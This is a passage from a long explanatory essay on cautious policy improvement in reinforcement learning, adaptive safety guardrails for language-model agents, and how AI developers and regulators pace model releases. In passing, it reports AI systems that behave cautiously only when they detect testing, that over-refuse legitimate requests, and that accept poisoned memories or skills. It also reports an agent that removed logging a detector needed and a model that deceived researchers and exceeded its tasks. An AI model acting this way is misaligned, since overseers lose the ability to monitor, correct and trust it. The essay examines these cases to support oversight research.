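If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting α to (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least A²/(8R) in the average discounted reward. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.05, the agent would follow the candidate in only one decision out of 800, and the guaranteed improvement would be 0.0003. Kakade and Langford also assume that the agent can restart from a chosen range of states, which is usually possible only in a simulator. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration*, a 2025 successor, presents a method that keeps a lower bound on performance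 when the agent can only approximate values. The method matched or beat standard methods on classical control tasks.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the idea to policies that are neural networks. Their bound is

true performance of new policy ≥ L − C · D, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

L is the performance predicted from the states that the old policy visits, and ε is now the largest advantage or disadvantage of any action. D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, so the bound penalises a large change in behaviour even if it occurs in only one state. The penalty also grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent.

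The bound is very cautious. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one is better than the other by the same amount in every state. Always choosing the better action would be an improvement. But the bound guarantees an improvement only while the probability of the better action stays below about 52.8 per cent when γ is 0.9, or about 50.25 per cent when γ is 0.99.

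Schulman and colleagues therefore relaxed the theory to obtain a practical algorithm. It keeps the average divergence within a limit chosen by the engineer, instead of penalising the largest divergence. The policies within that limit form the trust region. The algorithm tended to improve steadily on simulated swimming, hopping and walking and on Atari games. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that an update within the trust region can still reduce performance, by an amount that depends on the size of the region.

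The theory is even harder to apply to language model training, because developers usually do not discount later steps. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the guaranteed region has a radius of (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is zero when γ is 1, so the guarantee permits no change at all. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a new bound in which the length of the answer replaces 1/(1 − γ). According to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the classical penalty grows with the square of that length. The penalty is therefore 10,000 times larger for an answer of 10,000 tokens than for a task of 100 steps, which makes the guarantee useless. The paper's remedy is to exclude from the update any answer on which the old and new policies differ too much. An ordinary trust region is still useful in this setting, but developers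 set its size by experiment.

Small steps protect an agent only if it collects new data between them. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, consider an agent that must learn from a fixed dataset. If every trust region is centred on the original policy, the agent can hardly improve, but if each one is centred on the latest policy, the agent eventually reaches the same policy as if it had trusted the data completely, however small its steps. Windsurfing avoids this problem by testing each controller on the real plant.

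### Testing a candidate against the baseline

An operator who limits the size of a change still has to test whether the new policy is better. In high-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, the operator adopts a candidate policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance exceeds the performance of the policy now in use.

Suppose the baseline is known to earn 10 per trial. A candidate averages 10.6, with a standard deviation of 4 between trials. A one-sided 95 per cent lower bound after n trials is approximately

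10.6 − 1.645 × 4/√n.

This exceeds 10 once n reaches 121. If the candidate had averaged 10.3, the operator would have needed about 480 trials. If the operator also had to measure the baseline's performance, a lead of 0.6 would require about 240 trials of each policy.

A candidate whose true average is 10.6 has only about an even chance of passing a test of 121 trials, because its measured average will often be lower. An 80 per cent chance requires about 275 trials. The calculation also assumes one test of one candidate. If an operator tests 20 candidates that are no better than the baseline, one of them will pass on average.

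Running a bad candidate hundreds of times may be dangerous, so the method can use records of the baseline instead. Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded episodes that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. The weight is the product, over all steps, of

candidate's probability of the action / baseline's probability of the action.

Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the candidate chooses the first with 60 per cent probability. A ten-step episode that used only the first action gets a weight of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. In longer episodes, the weights become so uneven that a few records largely determine the estimate. With 100 steps, 5,000 recorded episodes give about as much information as 100 direct trials of the candidate. The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

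*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in a planner for automated cars. The researchers train candidate policies on one part of the recorded data, test them on another, and calculate the lower bound by a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test records. As a further safeguard, a rule-based policy drives whenever the learned one does not surpass it. When another car cut in suddenly, the planner's return was 44.7 per cent higher than that of PPO, a standard learning method that limits the size of updates. In emergency braking, it was 108.2 per cent higher. These figures support the planner as a whole, but they do not show how often the test accepted a worse policy.

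*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) measures that error rate on synthetic data. Its candidate policy can abstain where the evidence is unclear, leaving the decision to the baseline. The method was designed to adopt a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 per cent of the time, and it stayed within that limit over more than 2,000 repetitions.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

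Testing a whole policy means accepting or rejecting all its changes together, though they may be justified in some states and not in others. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) instead decide separately for each action in each state whether the policy may depart from the baseline. If the dataset contains an action in a state fewer than N times, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability of taking it there. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those sampled at least N times.

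For example, suppose that in some state the baseline chooses action A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. The dataset contains A and B hundreds of times but C only three times, with a good outcome each time. An ordinary learner might switch entirely to C. With N at 10, baseline bootstrapping keeps C at 20 per cent and gives the other 80 per cent to the better of A and B. A variant lets the agent lower the probability of C but not raise it.

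Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √[(2/N) × log(2SA · 2^S/δ)] − estimated improvement.

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and V the largest possible return. The estimated improvement is how much better the new policy performs on a model fitted to the data.

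The guarantee requires a very large amount of data. The first experiment used a grid of 25 squares with four actions and γ = 0.95. In that setting, leaving aside the estimated improvement, limiting the loss to 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would require N to be about 33 million. The experiments used values such as 5, 10 and 20, for which the theorem gives no useful bound, so the evidence for the method at those settings is experimental.

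That evidence is fairly strong for small tasks. On the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and measured the average score both overall and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and lucky results made them look better than they were. The bootstrapping variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1 per cent of runs, although the theorem does not cover it.

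A rival method that optimised for the worst environment consistent with the data did worse than ordinary learning. Maximising the worst case led it to avoid uncertainty by staying in the middle of the grid, where the data were most plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. Baseline bootstrapping responded to uncertainty by doing what had worked before.

The researchers also tried a simulated helicopter with a neural-network policy. No two states were exactly alike, so they replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar states the dataset contained. Ordinary deep Q-learning produced a policy worse than the baseline. Bootstrapping improved the average result when N was at least 1, and the average of the worst tenth of runs when N was at least 8.

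Nadjahi and colleagues soften the all-or-nothing threshold. In each state, they multiply the change in each action's probability by the uncertainty about that action, add up the results, and limit the total. Since uncertainty falls with the square root of the amount of data, four times as much data allows a change twice as large. In their experiments, the softer rule performed better and more safely than the original, although its general bound is weaker. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) combines a limit on policy changes with a learned model of the environment for agents that keep collecting data. On 57 Atari games, its algorithm matched or outperformed PPO.

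### The price of caution

All these methods delay good changes. In the example of the two policies, a test with an 80 per cent chance of accepting the better one took 275 trials. If the operator can run one trial a day on a test rig, and the deployed system also completes one task a day, the operator loses about 165 units of reward by waiting. The test still has a 20 per cent chance of rejecting the better policy.

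Caution can also preserve a poor baseline. Laroche and colleagues tested their bootstrapping method on randomly generated tasks with 50 states. When the baseline was only slightly better than acting at random, ordinary learning was safe and gave the best average results, while bootstrapping changed too little on small datasets. Only bootstrapping was safe when the baseline was close to the best possible policy. The method is therefore most useful to an operator who already has a good policy.

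More time does not necessarily solve the problem. If the baseline takes an action once per 1,000 visits to a state, the agent needs about 20,000 visits to reach a threshold of 20 samples. If the baseline never takes that action, the agent will never learn whether it is better. The agent again needs some deliberate exploration to make up for this lack of excitation.

The baseline may also have worsened since the operator last measured it. Suppose a change in the plant cuts the baseline's performance from 10 to 4 per trial, and a candidate now averages 7. An operator who still uses the old figure of 10 will reject the candidate however many trials it completes. An operator who uses the true figure of 4 would accept it after about five trials, given the same standard deviation.

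## Updating the safeguards around AI systems

A new controller can beat the baseline in every test and still be unsafe to deploy, because engineers designed the safeguards for the old one. Suppose a filter checks an assistant's answers for dangerous instructions, and its designers tested it only in English because the assistant wrote poor Swahili. If an update makes the assistant fluent in Swahili, the filter may miss dangerous answers in that language even though its score on the old tests is unchanged. Updating the safeguard carries a similar risk. If the assistant has only run behind a strict filter, loosening the filter may let through answers that nobody has tested.

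Language-model developers have mostly avoided the problem by freezing a model before they evaluate it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the results then stay valid until the next version, because people use the same model that evaluators tested. A model that learned during deployment would no longer be the one they tested. The essay imagines a coding assistant that refuses to write malware during evaluation. After release, users object to some of its refusals, mostly for legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that it should usually comply when a user objects, so after thousands of conversations it refuses less often, although nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Constant retesting could make this worse, since the assistant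 would learn from the tests too.

As one remedy, the essay suggests limiting how far a deployed model may drift from the tested version and automatically retesting it if it exceeds that limit. This resembles the limit on the distance between two controllers, but for controllers a theorem relates the distance to the loss of stability margin. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that no mature theory of this kind exists for learning AI systems.

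The essay's argument is a thought experiment, and in January 2026 its author expected continual learning in frontier models to be some way off. But an agent with frozen weights can already change through its saved memories. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that became more prone to unsafe actions after it stored memories of harmless completed tasks. Memories of refusals made it safer but also led it to refuse too many legitimate requests. The essay treats memory as a smaller problem because an operator can delete a harmful document. Deletion is not always enough for agents that turn memories into reusable skills. In one attack that the survey covers, a poisoned skill could survive the deletion of the record it came from.

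### A shield with outdated brakes

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested what happens when a guarded system changes. Their simulated vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting any of ten obstacles. A neural network proposes each action, and a shield checks the proposal against a model of the vehicle. If the action would leave too little room to stop, the shield substitutes the nearest safe one. It calculates

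braking distance = mass × (speed towards the obstacle)² / (2 × maximum braking force).

A vehicle with a mass of 1, a speed of 2 and a braking force of 2 needs a distance of 1 to stop. If worn brakes deliver a force of only 0.5, it needs a distance of 4, but a shield still set for a force of 2 lets it come within 1 of an obstacle. Engineers could assume weak brakes from the start, but a vehicle with good brakes would then have to stay four times as far away as necessary.

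The researchers trained five controllers with both the braking and the accelerating force at 2 and the mass at 1. They then varied the forces from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, and ran each controller for 100 episodes per setting in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Collisions | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Stale shield, old controller | Mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle | With strong brakes, reaches the goal less often than with a repaired shield |
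| Repaired shield, old controller | None | More interventions with weak brakes, more goals reached with strong ones, slightly worse with strong acceleration |
| Repaired shield, controller fine-tuned for 200,000 steps | Protected by the repaired shield | Better with strong acceleration, little difference elsewhere |
| Repaired shield, controller retrained for 2 million steps | Protected by the repaired shield | Better with strong acceleration, little difference elsewhere |

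Correcting a few numbers in the shield was enough to restore safety, and retraining the controller added little. Stolz and colleagues attribute this partly to the vehicle's simplicity and expect retraining to matter more in complex systems.

In the experiment, the simulator gave the shield the exact new values. An operator whose brakes wear out gradually would first have to detect the change, and detection involves delays and false alarms. The number of interventions would be a poor signal, because with a lighter vehicle or stronger acceleration the shield intervened more often, yet the vehicle performed as well as before or better.

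### AIR

A language-model agent has no braking force from which to recalculate a safeguard. The methods developed for such agents mostly wait for a failure and then write a new rule. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, present a system that works in four steps:

1. After the agent uses a tool, AIR selects the incident rules that developers have written for that tool.
2. The agent checks whether the condition in each rule holds, for example whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder.
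3. If it does, the agent follows the rule's instructions for containment and recovery. Here it deletes the copy, checks for others and abandons the task.
4. The agent writes a guardrail rule that will block similar plans in future, such as any plan to copy files from system directories into user folders.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 agents on 750 coding tasks, 250 simulated household tasks and 210 browser tasks, all designed to lead to harm. AIR detected 542 of the 567 incidents the coding agent caused. It detected all 143 household incidents and repaired the damage in 134, and it detected 44 of the 47 browser incidents and repaired the damage in 43. Of the 25 coding incidents it missed, 19 involved two kinds of faulty code. The researchers explain that the agent often failed to write the intended fault, but their incident count was meant to exclude such cases.

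These rates apply to kinds of incident that the developers foresaw, because the researchers wrote the incident rules from the benchmarks' lists of risks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the detection rate was 85 per cent for coding, 96 per cent for household tasks and 89 per cent for the browser. Some of its rules were too narrow, covering a metal fork in a microwave but no other metal object, while others were so broad that they treated the microwave as a fire hazard.

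The researchers tested the new guardrail rules by running a sample of the risky tasks three times, carrying the rules from each round into the next.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Guardrail rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54, 6, 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67, 5, 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8, 1, 0 | 6 |

AIR stopped 54 coding incidents with nine rules, so at least some of the rules must cover several tasks. But this test contained only risky tasks, so a rule that blocked all file copying would have scored as well. In a separate test, AIR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browser tasks. With only 85 tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent, and the agent completed only 8 of the 35 browser tasks.

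AIR does not test a new guardrail rule before it takes effect. A single incident is enough to create a rule, much as a certainty-equivalent controller acts on its latest estimate without accounting for the estimate's uncertainty.

### LiSA

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) requires more evidence and is designed for decisions that depend on local norms, such as what an assistant may tell a coworker. A language model with fixed weights allows or refuses each request, and users report some of its mistakes. At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules. When similar past cases have different correct answers, LiSA adds narrow rules for each answer. For example, coworkers may share information for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need.

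A broad rule affects decisions only if enough reports support it. With s reports in favour and c against, LiSA computes

confidence = 5th percentile of the Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution,

which describes how accurate the rule is likely to be, given the counts. The rule comes into use when its confidence reaches 0.55. If no report contradicts it, its confidence is 0.22 after one report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so it needs five. A single contradiction would then lower its confidence to 0.48 and take it out of use.

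If the reports are independent, a rule that passes has at most a 5 per cent chance of being right less than 55 per cent of the time. This is a modest guarantee, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The counts can also overstate the evidence. When LiSA creates a rule, it counts every report from that day's batch with the same correct answer in the rule's favour, even if the report concerns a different kind of case. If a batch contains seven corrections to "refuse" and one to "allow", every new refusal rule starts with seven reports in favour and one against, which is enough to pass at once. LiSA therefore tests the rule on the same reports that produced it. Local rules do not have to pass a threshold.

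The researchers simulated ten days of deployment at 50 requests a day on each of two privacy benchmarks, and five days at 60 requests a day on a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. They scored the guardrail on separate cases, with a measure that weights allowing and refusing equally and equals 1 for perfect decisions. The table shows the average final scores.

| Method | All reports correct | 20 per cent of reports wrong |
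|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Broad rules only, with no confidence threshold | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without its confidence threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The threshold makes little difference when users report accurately, but it prevents much of the damage when one report in five is wrong. Both results come from small simulations in which wrong reports were random and independent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated. Five users with the same misconception, or one attacker with five accounts, could meet the threshold.

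Checking where the reports come from might help. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe an experiment where an attacker supplied 3 of the 30 records that an agent used to build its skills. A gate that required support from varied sources blocked all 25 poisoned skills, though attackers who coordinate may be able to imitate such support.

### Learning a faster filter

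*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) applies a standard design for self-adaptive software, in which a loop monitors the system, analyses failures, plans a change and carries it out. A judge model reads every answer before the user sees it and blocks any it finds harmful. After each block, another model writes a rule for a fast filter on incoming requests. The rule takes effect once it passes an automatic format check, and an operator can switch it off later.

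Over five runs of 520 harmful requests each, an average of 0.27 per cent of attacks succeeded. However, Slater concedes that the judge alone, which does not adapt, would have kept this rate low. Adaptation mainly saved time and money. The judge takes about a second, while the filter takes 11 to 15 milliseconds. Using rules learned from 260 attacks, the filter blocked 178 of another 260 without the judge.

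The learned rules also blocked 4.38 per cent of harmless requests. Each run produced about 240 rules, so if their errors do not overlap, the average rule blocks about one harmless request in 5,500. That rate would look acceptable if each rule were tested alone. An operator who approves rules individually therefore also needs to limit the share of harmless requests that all the rules together block.

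### The four methods as adaptation rules

| Part | Shield repair | AIR | LiSA | Slater's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to watch | Recorded forces and mass | The agent's surroundings after each tool use | Mistakes that users report | The judge's verdict on each answer |
| Trigger | Any mismatch with the shield's values | One incident | The end of a day with new reports | One harmful answer |
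| Guarantee | No collisions, if the vehicle model is right | None | A weak limit on the inaccuracy of broad rules | None |
| Size of the change | The size of the mismatch | One new or revised rule | Up to three broad rules a day, plus local rules | One rule |
| Test | Agreement with the vehicle model | None before adoption | Confidence threshold for broad rules, which later reports can reverse | Format check, with a manual off switch |

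The shield repair has the strongest guarantee because engineers can write down the shield's assumptions exactly. LiSA is the only one of the three language-model methods that weighs the evidence for a rule before using it and can withdraw the rule automatically. AIR and Slater's filter respond sooner, which matters if the same failure could recur within hours. Either could first test each new rule on a stored set of harmless tasks. For Slater's filter, checking 260 stored requests would take a few seconds.

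The shield study is also the only one of the four that changed the guarded system. The other three presented new requests or tasks but did not update the guarded model during a test. Slater did test rules learned with one model on another model's failures. Rules learned with a Mistral model caught a Google model's only failure, but rules learned with the Google model caught none of the Mistral model's three. The samples are tiny, but the results give no reason to assume that learned rules will still work after a model update.

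### Adaptive and fixed safeguards at equal cost

An adaptive safeguard uses resources that a developer could use to build a better fixed one. AIR made harmless tasks take about 40 per cent longer. A stronger fixed checker could have used that time, but Xiao and colleagues did not compare the two. In a closer comparison, a small guardrail with LiSA made better decisions relative to its response time than larger fixed models did. But this comparison left out the resources needed to collect reports and write rules, and the fixed models received no reports.

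Pu and colleagues list the direct comparison among the field's open problems. They propose starting three copies of a system with the same model and safeguards. One would keep its safeguards fixed, another would adapt them by a fixed procedure, and the third would adapt them by a procedure that is itself revised. All three would face the same mix of new and familiar failures on the same budget, and independent checks would count violations, unnecessary refusals and successful corrections. Comparisons on equal budgets are rare even in research on self-improving systems. The survey cites a review of 114 studies, of which 26 were on recursive self-improvement and claimed to improve an improvement procedure. Only four of those 26 compared earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with matched budgets.

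Whether adding rules after failures is worthwhile probably depends on how often failures repeat. If each failure is different, the new rules burden the operator without ever blocking anything. In Slater's test, new attacks triggered only 45 of 159 learned rules, even though the attacks came from the same benchmark as those that had produced the rules.

### Whether the evidence can be trusted

Attackers can also change an adaptive safeguard by corrupting the evidence used to update it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned the benchmark that a self-improving coding system used to judge its progress. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. Further improvement on a clean benchmark did not remove the instruction, but using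 a benchmark that explicitly penalised the flaw did.

Evidence can also mislead without an attacker. In another study in the survey, agents continued to do well on tests they had written themselves while their performance on protected tests got worse. In a third, a candidate version of an agent removed the logging that a hidden detector needed, without correcting the behaviour that the detector was designed to find. Pu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping final approval, permissions and recovery outside the part of the system that a candidate can modify.

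Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, likewise list self-evolving agents and runtime monitoring among the open challenges. Chen and colleagues, whose survey covers 683 papers, add that blocking a harmful action does not repair its cause. For example, the memory that prompted the action may remain available for the next task. They found little evidence on whether repairs reach everything derived from the faulty memory or last once the agent starts adapting again. They also recommend developers keep records of refusals, failures and corrections, because an agent that stores only its successes has no evidence of where a new rule should not apply.

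## How AI developers and regulators decide when to respond

Software can add a rule to a filter, but people still decide whether an AI company trains, releases or withdraws a more capable model. The leading developers have published frontier safety policies, which describe how they intend to make these decisions for their most capable models.

### Thresholds in company policies

Under a typical policy, the company evaluates what a model can do and applies stronger safeguards if the model has reached a capability threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known threat. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before release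 for models that reach High, and during development as well for those that reach Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly, with thresholds called critical capability levels.

These policies specify which capabilities the company monitors and at what stage it needs safeguards, but the company must still use judgement to interpret the evidence. Nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, so the company has to infer this from question sets, harmless substitute tasks and expert opinion. It must also decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

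Developers have sometimes added protections before they were sure a model needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies accepted a higher chance of a false alarm in order to respond sooner, which made sense because the extra filters affected a fairly narrow range of requests.

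A company can also rewrite its policy, so outsiders can't treat a published threshold as a lasting guarantee. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets it relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, version 3 replaced this with a narrower commitment that depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors.

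### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

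The High and Critical capability thresholds in the 2025 framework don't cover any of these faults. OpenAI stopped the release because of how the model behaved, so a company that followed only the framework's thresholds might have released it. This supports leaving some room for judgement.

But outsiders will struggle to evaluate a standard they can't see. Suppose an existing model deceived its testers in 6 of 1,000 trials and a new one did so in 10. If the two models were equally deceptive, the new one would still do worse by at least this much in nearly a quarter of such comparisons. If the counts were 60 and 100 in 10,000 trials each, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur in about one comparison in 1,000. To judge whether a cancellation was a response to a real difference, outsiders need the standard, the results and the number of trials.

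OpenAI kept its baseline, the existing models, in service and rejected the candidate. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). Developers who use failed tests to guide a successor's training need fresh tests to check the result, just as LiSA's new rules had to be checked against reports other than the ones that produced them.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

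In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he announced what the company was doing about this and called these actions first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six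 Weeks*, adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and considers this a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because the company's other research continues, so the postponed run can start with better methods. But Amodei's main reason for the postponement was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and six weeks of work on those could be worth more than delaying capabilities by two or three days.

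The other step limits how quickly a new model can help build its successor. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. This resembles a dwell time for the older models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

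Amodei proposes a longer wait for legislation, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Lifland's medians for that version are about two months and three and a half to five months, with high uncertainty. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable systems. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks.

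Whether 14 days is enough also depends on what Anthropic wants to find out. To be 95 per cent confident that a model misbehaves on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, evaluators need about 30,000 independent tasks without a failure, or more than 2,100 a day for two weeks. They could run that many automated tests if each took a few minutes, but probably not if each required the model to work alone for several days. Neither kind of test helps if the model recognises that it is being tested.

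### OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on limits in advance. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. On a sample of text that the model has not seen,

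log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token).

Log-perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss, falls as a model's predictions improve. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 50 per cent.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The proposal is attractive because a company can measure loss without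 guessing which dangerous ability will appear next.

Models could reach the limit quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the earlier rate and less than seven weeks at the later one. If researchers needed a year to reach the monitoring milestone, developers would have to wait at the limit for about a month at the earlier rate and more than ten months at the later one.

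Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that loss does not measure.

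There is good evidence for the first objection. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates the effect for open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap had made reinforcement learning the main way to improve.

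*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a crude example of gaming, in which a very capable model never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and no perplexity limit would apply to it. An auditor would notice this, but might not notice training data chosen to worsen the score less obviously.

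Honest comparisons are difficult too, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and another splits it into 1,500, their models' log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second model has crossed a limit of 0.7. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than OpenAI's for this reason. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion if everyone used the same text.

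Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms during a limit and could use them all at once when it ended. This resembles what control engineers call windup, in which a controller whose actuator is stuck at its limit keeps accumulating corrections and overshoots when the actuator comes free. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict algorithmic progress as well. They still favour the perplexity limit, even as it stands, if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. Pachocki does not name one. Outside auditors might do this, since six large companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

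The table sets out the four cases as adaptation rules.

| Part | GPT-6.1 Astra | Pretraining delay | 14-day wait | Perplexity limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to watch | Behaviour in internal tests | State of security and alignment | Completion of training | Loss on unseen text, with other measurements |
| Trigger | Failure to meet the company's bar | Failure to meet a newly raised standard | Any model that advances the frontier | An agreed value, still to be chosen |
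| Guarantee | No announced error rate | No announced error rate | A fixed minimum wait | None yet |
| Size of the change | No release | At least six weeks | 14 days | No development past the limit |
| Test | A later model must meet the bar | Satisfactory progress by January | None announced | A milestone in monitoring |

The 14-day wait has the clearest trigger and size, but it ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned anything. The pretraining delay has a condition for ending, but Anthropic raised its standard and judged that it fell short of it at about the same time. That makes the delay more like an ad hoc response than the application of a rule, even though no incident prompted it.

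### Rules that public bodies wrote in advance

Medical regulators have a more complete model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version, which is awkward for software that its maker wants to retrain regularly. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to approve a series of changes beforehand through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI devices describes three parts:

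1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria and introduce the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

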